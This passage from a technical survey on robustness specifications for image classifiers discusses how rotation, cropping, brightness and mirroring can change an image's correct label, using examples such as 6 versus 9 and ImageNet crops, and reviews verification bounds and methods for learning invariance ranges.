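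Abstaining suits the loose tile, but how often the network has to abstain depends on where the bands fall. It rarely has to if the scanner only receives upright digits, but a system that receives tiles at every angle will abstain on at least a sixth of the sixes and nines.

### Exempting low-confidence images

A third approach keeps the ordinary classes but exempts images that the network classifies with low confidence. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues define confidence as the highest probability in the network's output. If this exceeds a threshold κ for an image, every image within the tolerance must receive the same class. Images near a decision boundary may change class, provided the network's confidence is low there.

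In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call this rule asymmetric and argue that it can fail even for networks that seem secure. They propose a symmetric version, in which two nearby images need the same class only if the network is confident about both. They intend it for systems that pass low-confidence cases to a person or postpone the decision.

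On the circle of rotated sixes, for example, suppose the network switches from 6 to 9 at 90 degrees and the tolerance is 30 degrees. Under the asymmetric rule, a confident image must be at least 30 degrees from the switch, so the network has to be unsure from about 60 to 120 degrees. Under the symmetric rule, being unsure from 75 to 105 degrees is enough, the same band as with abstention.

Both rules depend on the network's own confidence, which may not match how ambiguous the image is to people. A network with low confidence on every image passes trivially, so it is important to check how many real images are classified confidently enough for the guarantee to cover them.

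Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define confidence as the lead of the winning class's score over the next best, and they search for the smallest confidence above which no input changes its class under a given perturbation. Their tool, VHAGaR, handles rotation one angle at a time. For a rotation of exactly 10 degrees, the threshold on two convolutional MNIST networks was about 80% of the highest confidence the network could reach on any input. The most confident images in the dataset reached 30% on one network and 42% on the other. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the threshold was 89% and the most confident images reached 46%. These figures are averages over classes, but they suggest that the guarantee for rotation covers almost no real images.

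The guarantee is more useful for brightness. When the perturbation adds at most 0.1 to every pixel, the thresholds on the two MNIST networks were no higher than 22% and 13%, so the guarantee may cover many digits that the networks classify with high confidence.

The high thresholds for rotation come mostly from inputs that look nothing like digits. A search over every possible input can find noise patterns that the network confidently classifies as a 6 but classifies differently after a slight rotation. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead checked 70,000 images from the dataset, the 10-degree rotation fooled the two MNIST networks only at confidence levels up to about 11% and 15% of the maximum. This is again a reason to restrict the search to images that look like digits, if someone can describe them.

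Network size is another obstacle. Athavale and colleagues report that the earlier method for confidence-based global robustness handled networks with about 15 ReLU neurons (simple units that output zero for negative inputs), while theirs handles 500. Local verifiers already work on networks with thousands of neurons.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define a targeted version that forbids only certain changes of class. In their example, a network may mistake an altered image of a dog for a cat but not for a truck. A similar rule could allow a rotated 6 to be classified as a 9 but not as a 4. This removes the contradiction between the 6 and the 9, but it doesn't specify the angle at which the classification should change.

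### The cost of full rotation invariance

Networks with built-in rotation invariance can't abstain on inputs between a 6 and a 9, and the chain argument applies to them in full. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much accuracy they lose as a result.

They classify a network's built-in symmetry as correct, incorrect or extrinsic for each image and transformation. It is correct if the transformed image also occurs in practice and its true label changes in the way the symmetry requires. For an invariant network, this means that the label stays the same. The symmetry is incorrect if the transformed image occurs but its label doesn't change that way, and extrinsic if the transformed image never occurs. For a half-turn applied to ordinary upright digits, the symmetry is correct for a 0, incorrect for a 6 and extrinsic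 for a 4, since nobody writes an upside-down 4.

How the symmetry is classified depends on where the system is used as well as on the digit. If sheets sometimes enter the scanner upside down, its inputs will include upside-down fours. These are still fours, so the symmetry becomes correct for them.

The error bound uses orbits. The orbit of an image x, written Gx, is the set of all images that the transformations in G can make from it, here all its rotations. An invariant network must give the same answer throughout an orbit. If the orbit contains images with different true labels, the network does best by choosing the most frequent label and getting the rest wrong. Wang and colleagues call the unavoidable remainder the total dissent. With p(z) for how often the image z occurs (its probability density) and t(z) for its true label,

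k(Gx) = min over labels y of ∫ p(z)·[t(z) ≠ y] dz, taken over all z in Gx.

The square bracket is 1 if the label of z differs from y and 0 if it doesn't. Each image belongs to one orbit, so adding up the dissent of all orbits gives a lower bound on the error of the whole network:

err(f) ≥ ∫ k(Gx) dx, taken over a set F that contains one representative of each orbit.

The proof again splits the network's error into the errors within each orbit, then replaces each one with the smallest error that any single answer could achieve. An invariant classifier that picks the most frequent label in every orbit reaches this bound, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

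Suppose that the ten digits are equally frequent and that every 9 is a 6 rotated by 180°, with each shape equally common both ways up. Sixes and nines then share their orbits and make up 20% of the data. A network that gives one answer per orbit misclassifies at least half of the images in these orbits, so its error is at least 10%. The other eight digits add nothing to this minimum if none of them shares an orbit with another class. If 12% of the images were sixes and 8% were nines, in the same proportion for every shape, the minimum error would be 8%, reached by answering 6 for all the shared orbits.

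Wang and colleagues obtain the same 10% for a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections on printed digits. In practice, the network did slightly better because an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6 in some fonts.

A version of the bound from an earlier paper also closely predicted a measured accuracy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a network to identify which of eight angles three toy ducks had turned through between two pictures. In one variant, the correct answer changed sign whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Reversing the sign makes no difference for turns of 0 and 180 degrees, but for the other six angles, half of each orbit has the opposite label. The best possible accuracy for a rotation-invariant network is therefore 2/8 + 6/8 × 0.5, or 62.5%, and the trained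 network reached about that accuracy.

The bound assumes that each image has one true label, which may not hold under the source-object reading. If sheets arrive upright and upside down equally often, an image in the shape of a 6 is a 6 half the time and an upside-down 9 the other half. Every classifier then mislabels half of these images. The 10% error comes from the missing information about orientation, and an invariant network makes no more of these errors than any other.

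Extrinsic symmetry adds nothing to the bound, because images that never occur can't count as errors. In theory, then, requiring the answer 4 for an upside-down 4 adds no error if such images never occur. Experimental results are mixed. In the duck task, networks with extrinsic symmetry learned better than ordinary ones. But in a later robot task by Wang and colleagues, a network with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded in 71.5% of trials and an ordinary network in 99.5%, although the mirrored scenes never occurred. The robot had to tell left from right by small differences in shades of grey, and the mirror symmetry made that harder to learn. A range wider than the system needs may therefore reduce accuracy even where it requires no wrong labels.

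### From full circles to intervals

Most specifications cover an interval such as ±30 degrees, and Wang and colleagues' theorem does not apply to those. It requires G to be a group, meaning a set of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a member of the set. The set of all rotations is a group, but the rotations within ±30 degrees are not, because two 30-degree turns make a 60-degree turn, which is outside the interval.

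If the allowed transformations do not form a group, the images no longer fall into separate orbits. With a range of ±30 degrees, a 6 at 0 degrees can be rotated to 30, and a 6 at 30 can be rotated to 60, but a 6 at 0 cannot be rotated to 60. The ranges of neighbouring images overlap, so there is no closed set in which to count the most frequent label. A classifier that satisfies the ±30 degree specification around upright digits can label the same shape 6 in one orientation and 9 in the opposite one, so the 10% error bound for full invariance does not apply to it.

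*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a better tool for intervals. The method allows any set of changed images around each example and records which examples from different classes share a changed image. Let p_i be the frequency of example i and q_i the probability that the classifier is right on it even for the worst changed image in its range. When examples of different classes share a changed image, their q values sum to at most 1, because the classifier has to split its answers for that image among their classes. The best achievable accuracy is the largest possible sum of all p_i·q_i under these limits, which linear programming can find.

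Comparing examples in pairs isn't always enough to find the limit on accuracy. If three equally frequent examples from three classes overlap only in pairs, a classifier that answers partly at random can be right half the time, but if all three share one changed image, it can be right at most a third of the time. The number of such groups grows quickly with the dataset, so Dai and colleagues also compute bounds that take less computation because they consider only small groups.

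For the idealised digits, this method gives no loss below 90 degrees and a loss of 10% from 90 degrees on. With natural tilt the change is more gradual. Suppose the tilts of sixes and nines are spread evenly between −15 and 15 degrees, and the classifier switches its answer halfway between the two digits. With rotations of up to ±80 degrees, a 6 that already leans by 10 degrees or more in either direction can be rotated past the switching point. This affects a third of the sixes and, likewise, a third of the nines, so the loss is a third of 20%, or about 6.7%. The loss starts to rise from zero at 75 degrees and reaches 10% at 82.5. Beyond that point, a classifier that gets only one of the two digits right loses less than one that switches halfway, so the loss stays at 10%.

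This 10% and the bound for full invariance measure different errors. Dai and colleagues count an example as wrong if the classifier fails anywhere in the example's range, so a classifier could classify every upright digit correctly and still have a 10% error rate by their measure. Wang and colleagues count errors on the original, unrotated images, where a fully invariant network misclassifies half of the sixes and nines.

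## Datasets and tasks in which a transformation changes the correct answer

How badly 6 and 9 conflict under rotation depends on how closely a real 9 resembles an upside-down 6. The resemblance is close in house numbers, presumably because many of them are manufactured rather than handwritten.

### House numbers and handwriting

*Polar Transformer Networks* (2017) reports error rates for Street View House Numbers, a dataset of single digits cropped from street photographs, and for a version in which each digit is rotated by an angle between 0 and 360 degrees but keeps its original label. The rotated digits come from larger photographs, so the corners of each image show real background instead of blank space and don't reveal the rotation.

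The comparison is between an ordinary network, ResNet32, and a polar transformer network, which redraws the image in polar coordinates so that a rotation becomes a shift. Rotated sixes and nines are usually indistinguishable here, so a second run leaves them out.

| Error rate | Upright, all digits | Rotated, all digits | Upright, no 6 or 9 | Rotated, no 6 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 2.25% | 9.83% | 2.09% | 5.39% |
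| Polar transformer network | 2.82% | 7.90% | 2.85% | 3.96% |

Leaving out the two digits makes almost no difference on upright images. On rotated images it lowers the error by 4.4 percentage points for ResNet32 and by 3.9 for the polar transformer network, about half of the two networks' errors on those images. An engineer who read the 9.83% as poor robustness to rotation would try to fix many errors that training cannot remove.

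Both networks still seem to have done somewhat better than guessing. If one image in seven shows a 6 or a 9, guessing between them would raise a network's error by about 6.5 percentage points. The networks may have used the neighbouring digits, which are often visible at the sides of the picture and turn with it.

*CyCNN* (2020) handles the same problem on house numbers by treating 6 and 9 as one class in training and testing. It keeps all ten labels for rotated MNIST, which is possible because a network can still tell most rotated sixes from rotated nines. A standard network (VGG19) trained on rotated digits made 39 errors on the 10,000 rotated MNIST test images (99.61% accuracy). About a fifth of those images are sixes and nines, so even if every error fell on these two digits, the network got about 98% of them right. *Learning Equivariant Representations* reports a similar result on the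 separate MNIST-rot benchmark, where the best polar network had an error of 0.89%.

A network can therefore predict fairly reliably from the handwriting which way up a digit was written. On the source-object reading, a network can nearly meet a full-circle specification for handwritten digits, but images of house numbers often lack the information needed to meet the same specification. Neither result settles the viewer reading, because people may not notice the clues that the networks use.

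### Classes defined by direction or colour

Some label changes can be identified without an experiment because the class definition includes the property that the transformation changes. For example, mirroring an image turns a mandatory left-turn sign into a right-turn sign. Mirroring has no magnitude to reduce, so the specification must either include it or leave it out. If the specification includes mirroring but keeps the original label, it requires "left" for an arrow that points right. This conflicts with the label "right" required for the real right-turn signs that the dataset presumably also contains. The correct specification swaps the two labels when the image is mirrored. A no-entry sign keeps its label because it looks the same when mirrored.

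Changing the hue of a traffic light can change the correct answer. Image software usually represents hue as an angle on a colour circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120, so a shift of 120 degrees turns a red lamp green. But red shifted forward by 30 degrees and yellow shifted back by 30 are the same orange, so by the overlap limit a range of ±30 degrees is already too wide for a classifier that sees only the lamp. Amber lamps are more orange than pure yellow, which lowers the limit further. A picture of the whole signal also shows which lamp is lit. A green light in the top position, where red belongs, gives a driver two conflicting cues, and the safest answer may be neither "stop" nor "go".

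A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side. If the network only reports whether there are signs of pneumonia, the answer should probably stay the same. If it also reports which lung is affected, left and right must swap. If it detects dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart lies on the right, mirroring a healthy image changes the correct label from negative to positive. An engineer therefore needs to know the task to decide whether mirroring preserves the label.

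### Crops that remove the object

Most training on ImageNet uses random crops resized to full size. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual setting draws the share of the image to keep uniformly from 8% to 100%. About 46% of the crops therefore contain less than half of the image.

Such a crop can miss the object that gave the image its label. A crop of a photograph labelled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard, the flat cap that goes with the gown, but it is still labelled "academic gown" in training. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel. Both "mortarboard" and "wheel" are ImageNet classes, so the correct label has changed, as it does for a rotated 6.

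In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured how random cropping affects individual classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks with different minimum crop sizes and averaged 20 training runs per setting. As the minimum fell from the whole image to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared random crops with fixed central crops and found that random crops reduced accuracy on about 12% of the classes, including a 22-point drop on "cassette player". The names of the harmed classes showed no pattern, so a developer could hardly have predicted them.

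Balestriero and colleagues also estimated how small a crop can get before it loses its label, by measuring the accuracy of six pretrained networks on cropped images of each class. Averaged over all classes, the label seemed to stay correct until the crop kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. They found similar differences between classes when they erased patches of the image or altered its colours. A single crop range for all of ImageNet would therefore be too wide for some classes and needlessly narrow for others.

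These figures describe what networks can recognise, but people might recognise smaller crops. The six networks agreed on which classes were sensitive, but all had learned from the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Balestriero and colleagues prove that if a transformation changes the true label of some training images but training keeps the old label, a network that fits the training data perfectly must misclassify the changed images. By the same reasoning, if a specification requires the old label for images whose true label has changed, a network proven to satisfy it must misclassify those images.

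But a drop in a class's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the crops changed its labels. In the same study, weight decay, a training method that keeps a network's weights small, also hurt some classes and helped others, even though it doesn't alter any image.

Part of the drop also comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several objects or fit several class names. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore rescored the networks, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any label in a human-checked set of plausible labels for the image. For the 50 classes that stronger cropping had harmed most, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the best result under the new scoring. However, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points. About half of the confusions they examined in the most affected classes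 were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, 16% involved classes that are almost the same (ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses"), and 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Using milder crops for the harmed classes alone may not stop the harm. When Balestriero and colleagues removed random crops from only those classes, accuracy on them kept falling as the crops of the other classes got stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. When a network learns from crops of car images that a wheel is a "car", it starts to call real pictures of wheels cars too, which lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class.

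The researchers tested the idea on the 50 classes that gained the most false positives under strong cropping. For each class, they chose the crop setting that produced the fewest false positives and false negatives combined. Accuracy on the classes harmed by strong cropping rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.7%. Using milder crops for every class raised accuracy on the harmed classes further, to 59.1%, but reduced overall accuracy to 74.7%.

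The crop range that a specification allows for "car" depends on which other classes are on the label list. If "wheel" isn't on the list, "car" may be a good answer for a picture of a car's wheel. If someone adds "wheel" later, the range for "car" has to shrink, even though the pictures are the same.

### Brightness on a scale with limits

Brightness ranges are usually symmetric, such as ±0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clipping sets any value beyond the scale to the nearest end, so the same range affects dark and bright images very differently.

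A brightness shift range of ±0.3 can produce a blank image from both dark and bright inputs, at opposite ends of the range. If all pixels in a dark image, object and background, lie between 0.10 and 0.30, a shift of −0.3 sets every pixel to 0 and the object vanishes. A shift of +0.3 moves the values to between 0.40 and 0.60 and preserves every difference between pixels. In a bright image with values from 0.75 to 0.95, a shift of +0.3 turns every pixel white, while −0.3 moves the values to between 0.45 and 0.65 and loses nothing.

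For an image whose darkest pixel is m and whose brightest is M, a shift c causes no clipping as long as

−m ≤ c ≤ 1 − M.

The image is blank once c ≤ −M or c ≥ 1 − m. The dark image does not clip for shifts between −0.10 and +0.70, and the bright one does not clip between −0.75 and +0.05. A symmetric range that avoids clipping in both can't be wider than ±0.05, which leaves out most of the shifts that either image can take without clipping. VeriVis's range of ±100 on a scale of 0 to 255 corresponds to about ±0.39, which is wide enough to blank both images.

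These limits are easy to compute for each image, but many photographs contain a few pure black and pure white pixels, and the formula then allows no shift. It makes more sense to apply the formula only to the object and its immediate surroundings. Some clipping is harmless if enough contrast remains to recognise the object, and even an unclipped image may be too dark or too bright for people to read.

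### Outputs that should move

If an output should be equivariant, the specification needs a rule for how that output changes when the input is transformed. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* uses cars in aerial photographs as an example. If the photograph rotates by 45 degrees, the answer to "is there a car?" stays the same, the marked positions of the cars rotate with the photograph, and each car's estimated heading changes by 45 degrees.

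Bounding boxes are straightforward as long as the image only shifts. By the rule of Hu and colleagues, if a box has its corner at (u, v), width w and height h, a shift of a pixels to the right and b pixels down should give the box

(u + a, v + b, w, h).

Even this rule fails at the edge of the frame. In an image 640 pixels wide, a car's box might run from 560 to 620. After a shift of 40 pixels to the right, the box should end at 640 and be narrower than before. After a shift of 80 pixels, the car is out of the frame. The range must stay below 80 pixels, or the specification must allow the detection to disappear.

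Rotation is harder because most detectors draw upright boxes. If an object with a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall is turned by 30 degrees, the new upright box is about 85 pixels wide for a rectangle that fills the original box, but only about 61 for an ellipse. The engineer can't tell from the original box which width is correct, so they need the object's outline or a generous tolerance.

For a network that steers a car, the correct output also depends on why the image changed. If the road appears further to the left because the camera has slipped on its mount, the steering angle should not change, but if the car has drifted to the right, the network should steer back. A single image may not be enough to tell which happened. If the image is mirrored, however, the correct steering angle always changes sign.

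No single steering angle is exactly right, so tests of steering networks need a tolerance. One rule sets it from the network's own errors. With θ̂ for the angle a human driver chose, θ_c for the network's answer on the changed image and MSE for its mean squared error on unchanged images, the rule is

(θ̂ − θ_c)² ≤ λ · MSE.

The tester chooses λ, and a small value produces false alarms while a large one hides real failures. For a network with an MSE of 0.06, on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees, the typical error is about 6 degrees. With λ = 5, the rule accepts errors of up to 13.7 degrees, which could be dangerous at speed. The rule also allows larger errors from a less accurate network, so a tolerance based on the vehicle would be better.

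The rule still uses the driver's angle for the original image, so it only makes sense for changes that shouldn't affect the steering much. A tester can try to filter out other changes by dropping every setting at which the network's average error rises far above its usual level. This removes large rotations, for which the correct angle may be different, but it also removes settings at which the network performs badly even though the correct angle has barely changed.

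### Four ways to write the specification

When the correct answer varies within the parameter range, the standard specification is wrong for part of that range. At least four repairs are possible, and each involves a trade-off.

The engineer can cut the range separately for each class or each image. With C(x) for the range that suits image x, the requirement becomes

for every c in C(x), f(T(x, c)) = y.

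For the neat 8, C(x) might include rotations from −20 to 20 degrees and from 160 to 200. For brightness, it could run from −m to 1 − M. Existing verifiers can handle this form without modification because they already prove each image separately. However, the specification doesn't cover anything outside C(x), so a network may classify a 6 on its side as a 4 and still pass. This is a real weakness if the system meets such images in use. Someone also has to choose the ranges by judgement or learn them from data, and a range shared by a whole class will be wrong for its unusual members.

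Another option is to let the required answer follow the transformation. Let A(c, y) be the correct answer after a change of size c, and let τ be the tolerance:

for every c in C, the distance between f(T(x, c)) and A(c, y) is at most τ.

For a shifted box, A moves the corner and τ is a number of pixels. For mirrored arrow signs, A swaps "left" and "right", and τ is zero. This form keeps the full range and still constrains the network's answer on every image in it, but it requires a formula for A, and the rotated box shows that one may not exist. It also permits any error smaller than τ. Verification is harder too, because the correct answer varies across the range. If the verifier checks shifts in pieces of 2 pixels, the correct position moves by 2 pixels within each piece. A verifier that bounds the network's answer and the correct answer separately can't confirm even a perfect network unless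 τ is at least 2. Bounding the difference between the two directly can reduce this problem.

Where the answer is ambiguous, the specification can permit several answers. With S(x, c) for the set of acceptable answers, possibly including the abstention ⊥, it reads

for every c in C, f(T(x, c)) is in S(x, c).

Under the viewer reading, S for a 6 might contain only 6 for rotations up to 60 degrees; 6, 9 and ⊥ from 60 to 120 degrees; and only 9 from 120 to 180 degrees. The multi-label scoring of Kirichenko and colleagues similarly accepts any plausible label for an unchanged image. *CyCNN*'s merged class corresponds to allowing both 6 and 9 at every angle. This is simple, but the network no longer has to tell house number 16 from 19, even when the sign is upright.

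A permitted set also doesn't require the network to answer consistently. Between 60 and 120 degrees, the network can switch between 6 and 9 with every small rotation and still satisfy the specification. The engineer should therefore keep the sets as small as possible and, where they include ⊥, measure how often the network abstains. For images whose label has disappeared, such as a blank white frame, ⊥ can be the only permitted answer.

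The last form requires the network to be right with a stated probability. Let D be a distribution over the parameter, for example the tilts that the system's camera actually produces, and let t(x, c) be the true label of the changed image:

P[f(T(x, c)) = t(x, c)] ≥ 1 − δ, with c drawn from D.

This suits transformations with no sharp limit. If tilts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, only about 0.27% exceed 30 degrees. If the label changes only beyond 30 degrees and δ is 1%, the engineer could use the original label y in place of t(x, c), because those rare cases fit within the permitted error.

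Random testing can support such a claim even when the network is too large for a verifier. If a network gives the correct answer for an image at 2,995 tilts drawn at random from D, the tester can be 95% confident that the network's failure rate on that image is below 0.1% for tilts drawn from D.

The guarantee's value depends on how accurate D is, and it does not restrict where the failures occur. A network that fails at every tilt between 0 and 0.25 degrees also stays within the 1% limit, but a camera tilted at 0.1 degrees would then produce a wrong answer every time. An attacker who can choose the angle could cause these errors deliberately.

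## Estimating ranges from training data

An engineer can try to estimate a range from images instead of choosing it by judgement. Most methods for this come from research on training better networks, so they need some care when used for specifications.

### Augerino

In *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) introduce Augerino, a method that learns a rotation range, −θ to θ, by adjusting θ together with the network's weights. For each training image, Augerino draws a random number ε between −1 and 1, rotates the image by θ·ε, and keeps its label. If θ is 40 degrees and ε is 0.5, the image turns by 20 degrees, and the training software can calculate whether a slightly larger θ would have increased the network's error.

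For rotation, training minimises

L(θ, w) = (average of ℓ(f_w(R_φ x), y) over φ from −θ to θ) − λ·θ²,

where R_φ x is the image turned by φ and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. The last term rewards wider ranges, and λ sets its weight. Without it, training has no reason to widen the range, because a network that already fits the upright images gains nothing from fitting rotated ones too. With it, θ grows as long as the rotated images are easy to classify. When rotated images of one class start to look like another class, the penalty rises, and θ settles where widening the range costs as much as it earns.

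Benton and colleagues tested this on pictures of two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy. They tilted each picture by up to 45 degrees from either upright or upside down, and used four labels, one for each character in each position. Augerino learned a range of about ±45 degrees, whether its starting range was too wide or too narrow. In another test, the label was the angle by which a photograph of a face had been turned, so any further rotation made the label wrong. The learned range shrank to a width of 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree.

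The 45 degrees in the Mario test is the overlap limit for that dataset. The most tilted upright and upside-down Marios are 90 degrees apart, so their ranges meet when θ reaches 45 degrees. If Benton and colleagues had not tilted the pictures, the limit would have been 90 degrees. Augerino therefore estimates how far images can turn before the labels in the dataset conflict. Like the overlap limit, this estimate can rule out a wide range but can't justify a narrower one.

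Augerino also works with an average, while a specification covers every image in the range. If the tilts in the Mario test are spread evenly and θ grows to 50 degrees, only about 0.3% of the rotated pictures cross the line between upright and upside down. These pictures add little to the average penalty, but even one makes a verifier's specification wrong.

The result also depends on the reward term. Benton and colleagues found similar ranges for values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1. However, *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) repeated the Mario test with a related method, AugNet. It found the correct angle with its own reward term but missed it with Augerino's. The definition of θ also varies between papers, which matters when copying a learned value. Benton and colleagues' range runs from −θ to θ, but in the ImageNet version in *Grounding inductive biases in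 natural images* it runs from −θ/2 to θ/2.

On rotated MNIST, where every digit keeps its original label, Augerino learned a rotation range covering the full circle, and the network reached 98.9% accuracy. That range is correct on the source-object reading, but it depends on what the labellers of the training data counted as the true label. If people had relabelled the digits after rotation, many sixes would have become nines and the learned range would probably have been narrower.

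Augerino learns one range for the whole dataset. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) argues against this and learns a separate range for each class, so a 0 could have a wider range than a 6.

### Partial equivariance and MNIST6-180

A rotation-equivariant network typically applies each filter at many angles and keeps all the responses. Rotating the image then only shifts the responses from one angle to another, and a final step that ignores which angle each response came from makes the answer the same at every rotation.

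In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2022), each layer can keep the responses for only part of the circle, such as −90 to 90 degrees, and learns how large that part should be. As the image turns, some responses leave this part and others enter it, so later layers can distinguish an upright image from an upside-down one. The method needs no reward for wide ranges, because training starts from the full circle and narrows it where that helps.

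Romero and Lohit's test, MNIST6-180, uses only handwritten sixes. They rotate the sixes around the full circle and label each result 6 if it is within 90 degrees of upright, and 9 otherwise. A fully equivariant network can't use the orientation, so it scores 50.0%, the same as guessing, while a partially equivariant network scores 100.0%. When they rotate a test image through the full circle, this network's predicted probability of 6 is high within 90 degrees of upright and low elsewhere.

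The curve shows that a network can learn where a label changes, but Romero and Lohit's labelling rule set that change at 90 degrees. The dataset contains no real nines, and nobody asked people what they would call a 6 on its side. If the rule had changed the labels at 70 degrees, the network would presumably have learned 70.

The perfect score is also a little surprising. If the test angles cover the circle evenly, about 1% of the images are within one degree of one of the two angles where the label changes. Handwritten sixes slant by more than that, so the network should get some of these images wrong. Perhaps few of the test angles were close to 90 degrees.

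An engineer can't infer the whole network's range from a single layer. Romero and Lohit found that their networks often narrow the range in a middle layer and widen it again later. The practical way to find the whole network's range is to rotate images and record the network's answers, as they did for the 6.

### Ranges for individual images

*RECON* estimates a range for each image without labels. It starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and redraws it. This autoencoder separates the image into a description of its shape, which stays the same when the image is rotated, and an angle relative to a reference orientation. The reference orientation is arbitrary, so the autoencoder may redraw every 7 lying on its side.

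To correct this, RECON takes an image and finds the images with the most similar descriptions (ten for MNIST). It computes the average direction of their angles and subtracts it from each one. The average is the natural pose, usually upright, and the spread of the corrected angles is the estimated range. RECON then trains two more networks to predict the correction and the range for new images.

On its own, the autoencoder redraws sixes and nines as the same shape in the same orientation. Its descriptions of the two digits still differ enough that most sixes and nines have neighbours of their own digit. RECON therefore calculates a separate average orientation for each digit. These averages are about half a turn apart, so RECON recovers an upright 6 and an upright 9 as two natural poses.

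In one test, the researchers rotated the digits 0 to 4 by up to 60 degrees and the digits 5 to 9 by up to 90, and RECON's estimates closely matched these limits. But an oval 0 is still a 0 after a 90-degree rotation, so its estimated limit of 60 degrees describes the rotations in the dataset, not all the rotations that preserve the label. According to the paper, the method approximates only the poses observed in the data. The method also found poses near 180 degrees for a few very symmetrical eights.

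The method is harder to apply to photographs. Rotating a street scene rotates everything in it, while the engineer may only care about one car. Changing backgrounds also make similar objects hard to find. Even on small pictures of clothing, the ten nearest neighbours of a sneaker may all be ankle boots, which would give the sneaker the boots' range.

*RECON* also discusses two earlier methods, both from 2024, that adapt to individual inputs. Variational partial group convolutions extend Romero and Lohit's approach to do this, but they don't produce a clear range for each image. The symmetry-aware generative model learns a distribution of transformations for each image, but the distribution is relative to an arbitrary orientation, and the model also merges 6 and 9.

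### Learning a change from pairs of images

Some changes have no simple parameter. If a lamp moves across a room, the shadows, reflections and colours change together, and no formula based on the photograph alone describes the result. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn such changes from pairs of images, each with an original x and a changed version x̃ of the same scene.

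One method is to train an encoder and a generator on pairs of original and changed images. The encoder turns each pair into a code, a list of numbers describing the change, and the generator redraws the changed image from the original and the code. The parameter range is the set of all codes within a distance r of the centre, and the perturbation set contains every image the generator draws from the original and a code in that range.

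To choose r, Wong and Kolter use pairs they kept out of training. For each original image, the model predicts an average code μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and for each pair, the encoder gives the code μ(x, x̃). The radius is the largest distance they find, measured in units of the spread:

r = max over held-out pairs of ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖.

All the held-out codes then lie inside the range, and the perturbation set contains an approximate copy of each changed image. The method may not need many pairs. In a test with rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits, a model trained on one changed copy per digit reproduced new changes about as accurately as one trained on an unlimited supply.

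Because r is a maximum, one faulty pair can set it for the whole dataset. If someone accidentally pairs photographs of two different rooms, the range may have to include changes that turn one room into the other. A lower percentile of the distances would be less sensitive to such errors, but the choice of percentile affects the measured accuracy. In an experiment with blurred, foggy and otherwise degraded CIFAR10 photographs, Wong and Kolter tested a network at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Its accuracy against the worst change found was 72.1%, 66.1% and 55.6%, respectively.

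Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the radius may also admit changes that appear in none of the pairs, and that some may be unwanted. For example, a code can be as long as that of the strongest observed change but point in a direction no pair covers. They still prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, to avoid underestimating an attacker. This makes sense for training against attacks, but it is less safe for a specification, because too large a set may require wrong answers.

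A pair also shows only that a change occurred. If one photograph in a pair was taken in near darkness, the method still includes it in the range, even though a person might not recognise anything in it. The labels therefore need to be checked before the pairs can support a specification. The radius is hard to review too. For a set of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions, the largest radius was 17, which no lighting engineer could compare with a real room.

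### Measuring the distance between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* takes its bound from distances between training images. For each image, it finds the nearest training image with a different label under the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the smallest of these distances is d, norm balls with a radius below d/2 around training images with different labels don't overlap.

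| Dataset | Radius usual in experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| Street View House Numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual radii are well below the limit, so overlap doesn't explain why networks fail at those radii. But the figure for house numbers leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. One image appears more than once with different labels, so the distance would be zero if those three were kept. Restricted ImageNet has similar duplicates. Removing an obvious labelling mistake is reasonable, but someone has to decide whether each close pair is a mistake or an ambiguous image, and the bound depends on that decision.

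The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. Some dogs look like cats, and adding an image of one could lower the minimum. *OCCAM* (2024) found that classes in Tiny ImageNet are typically separated too, both in pixels under several norms and in features computed by trained networks.

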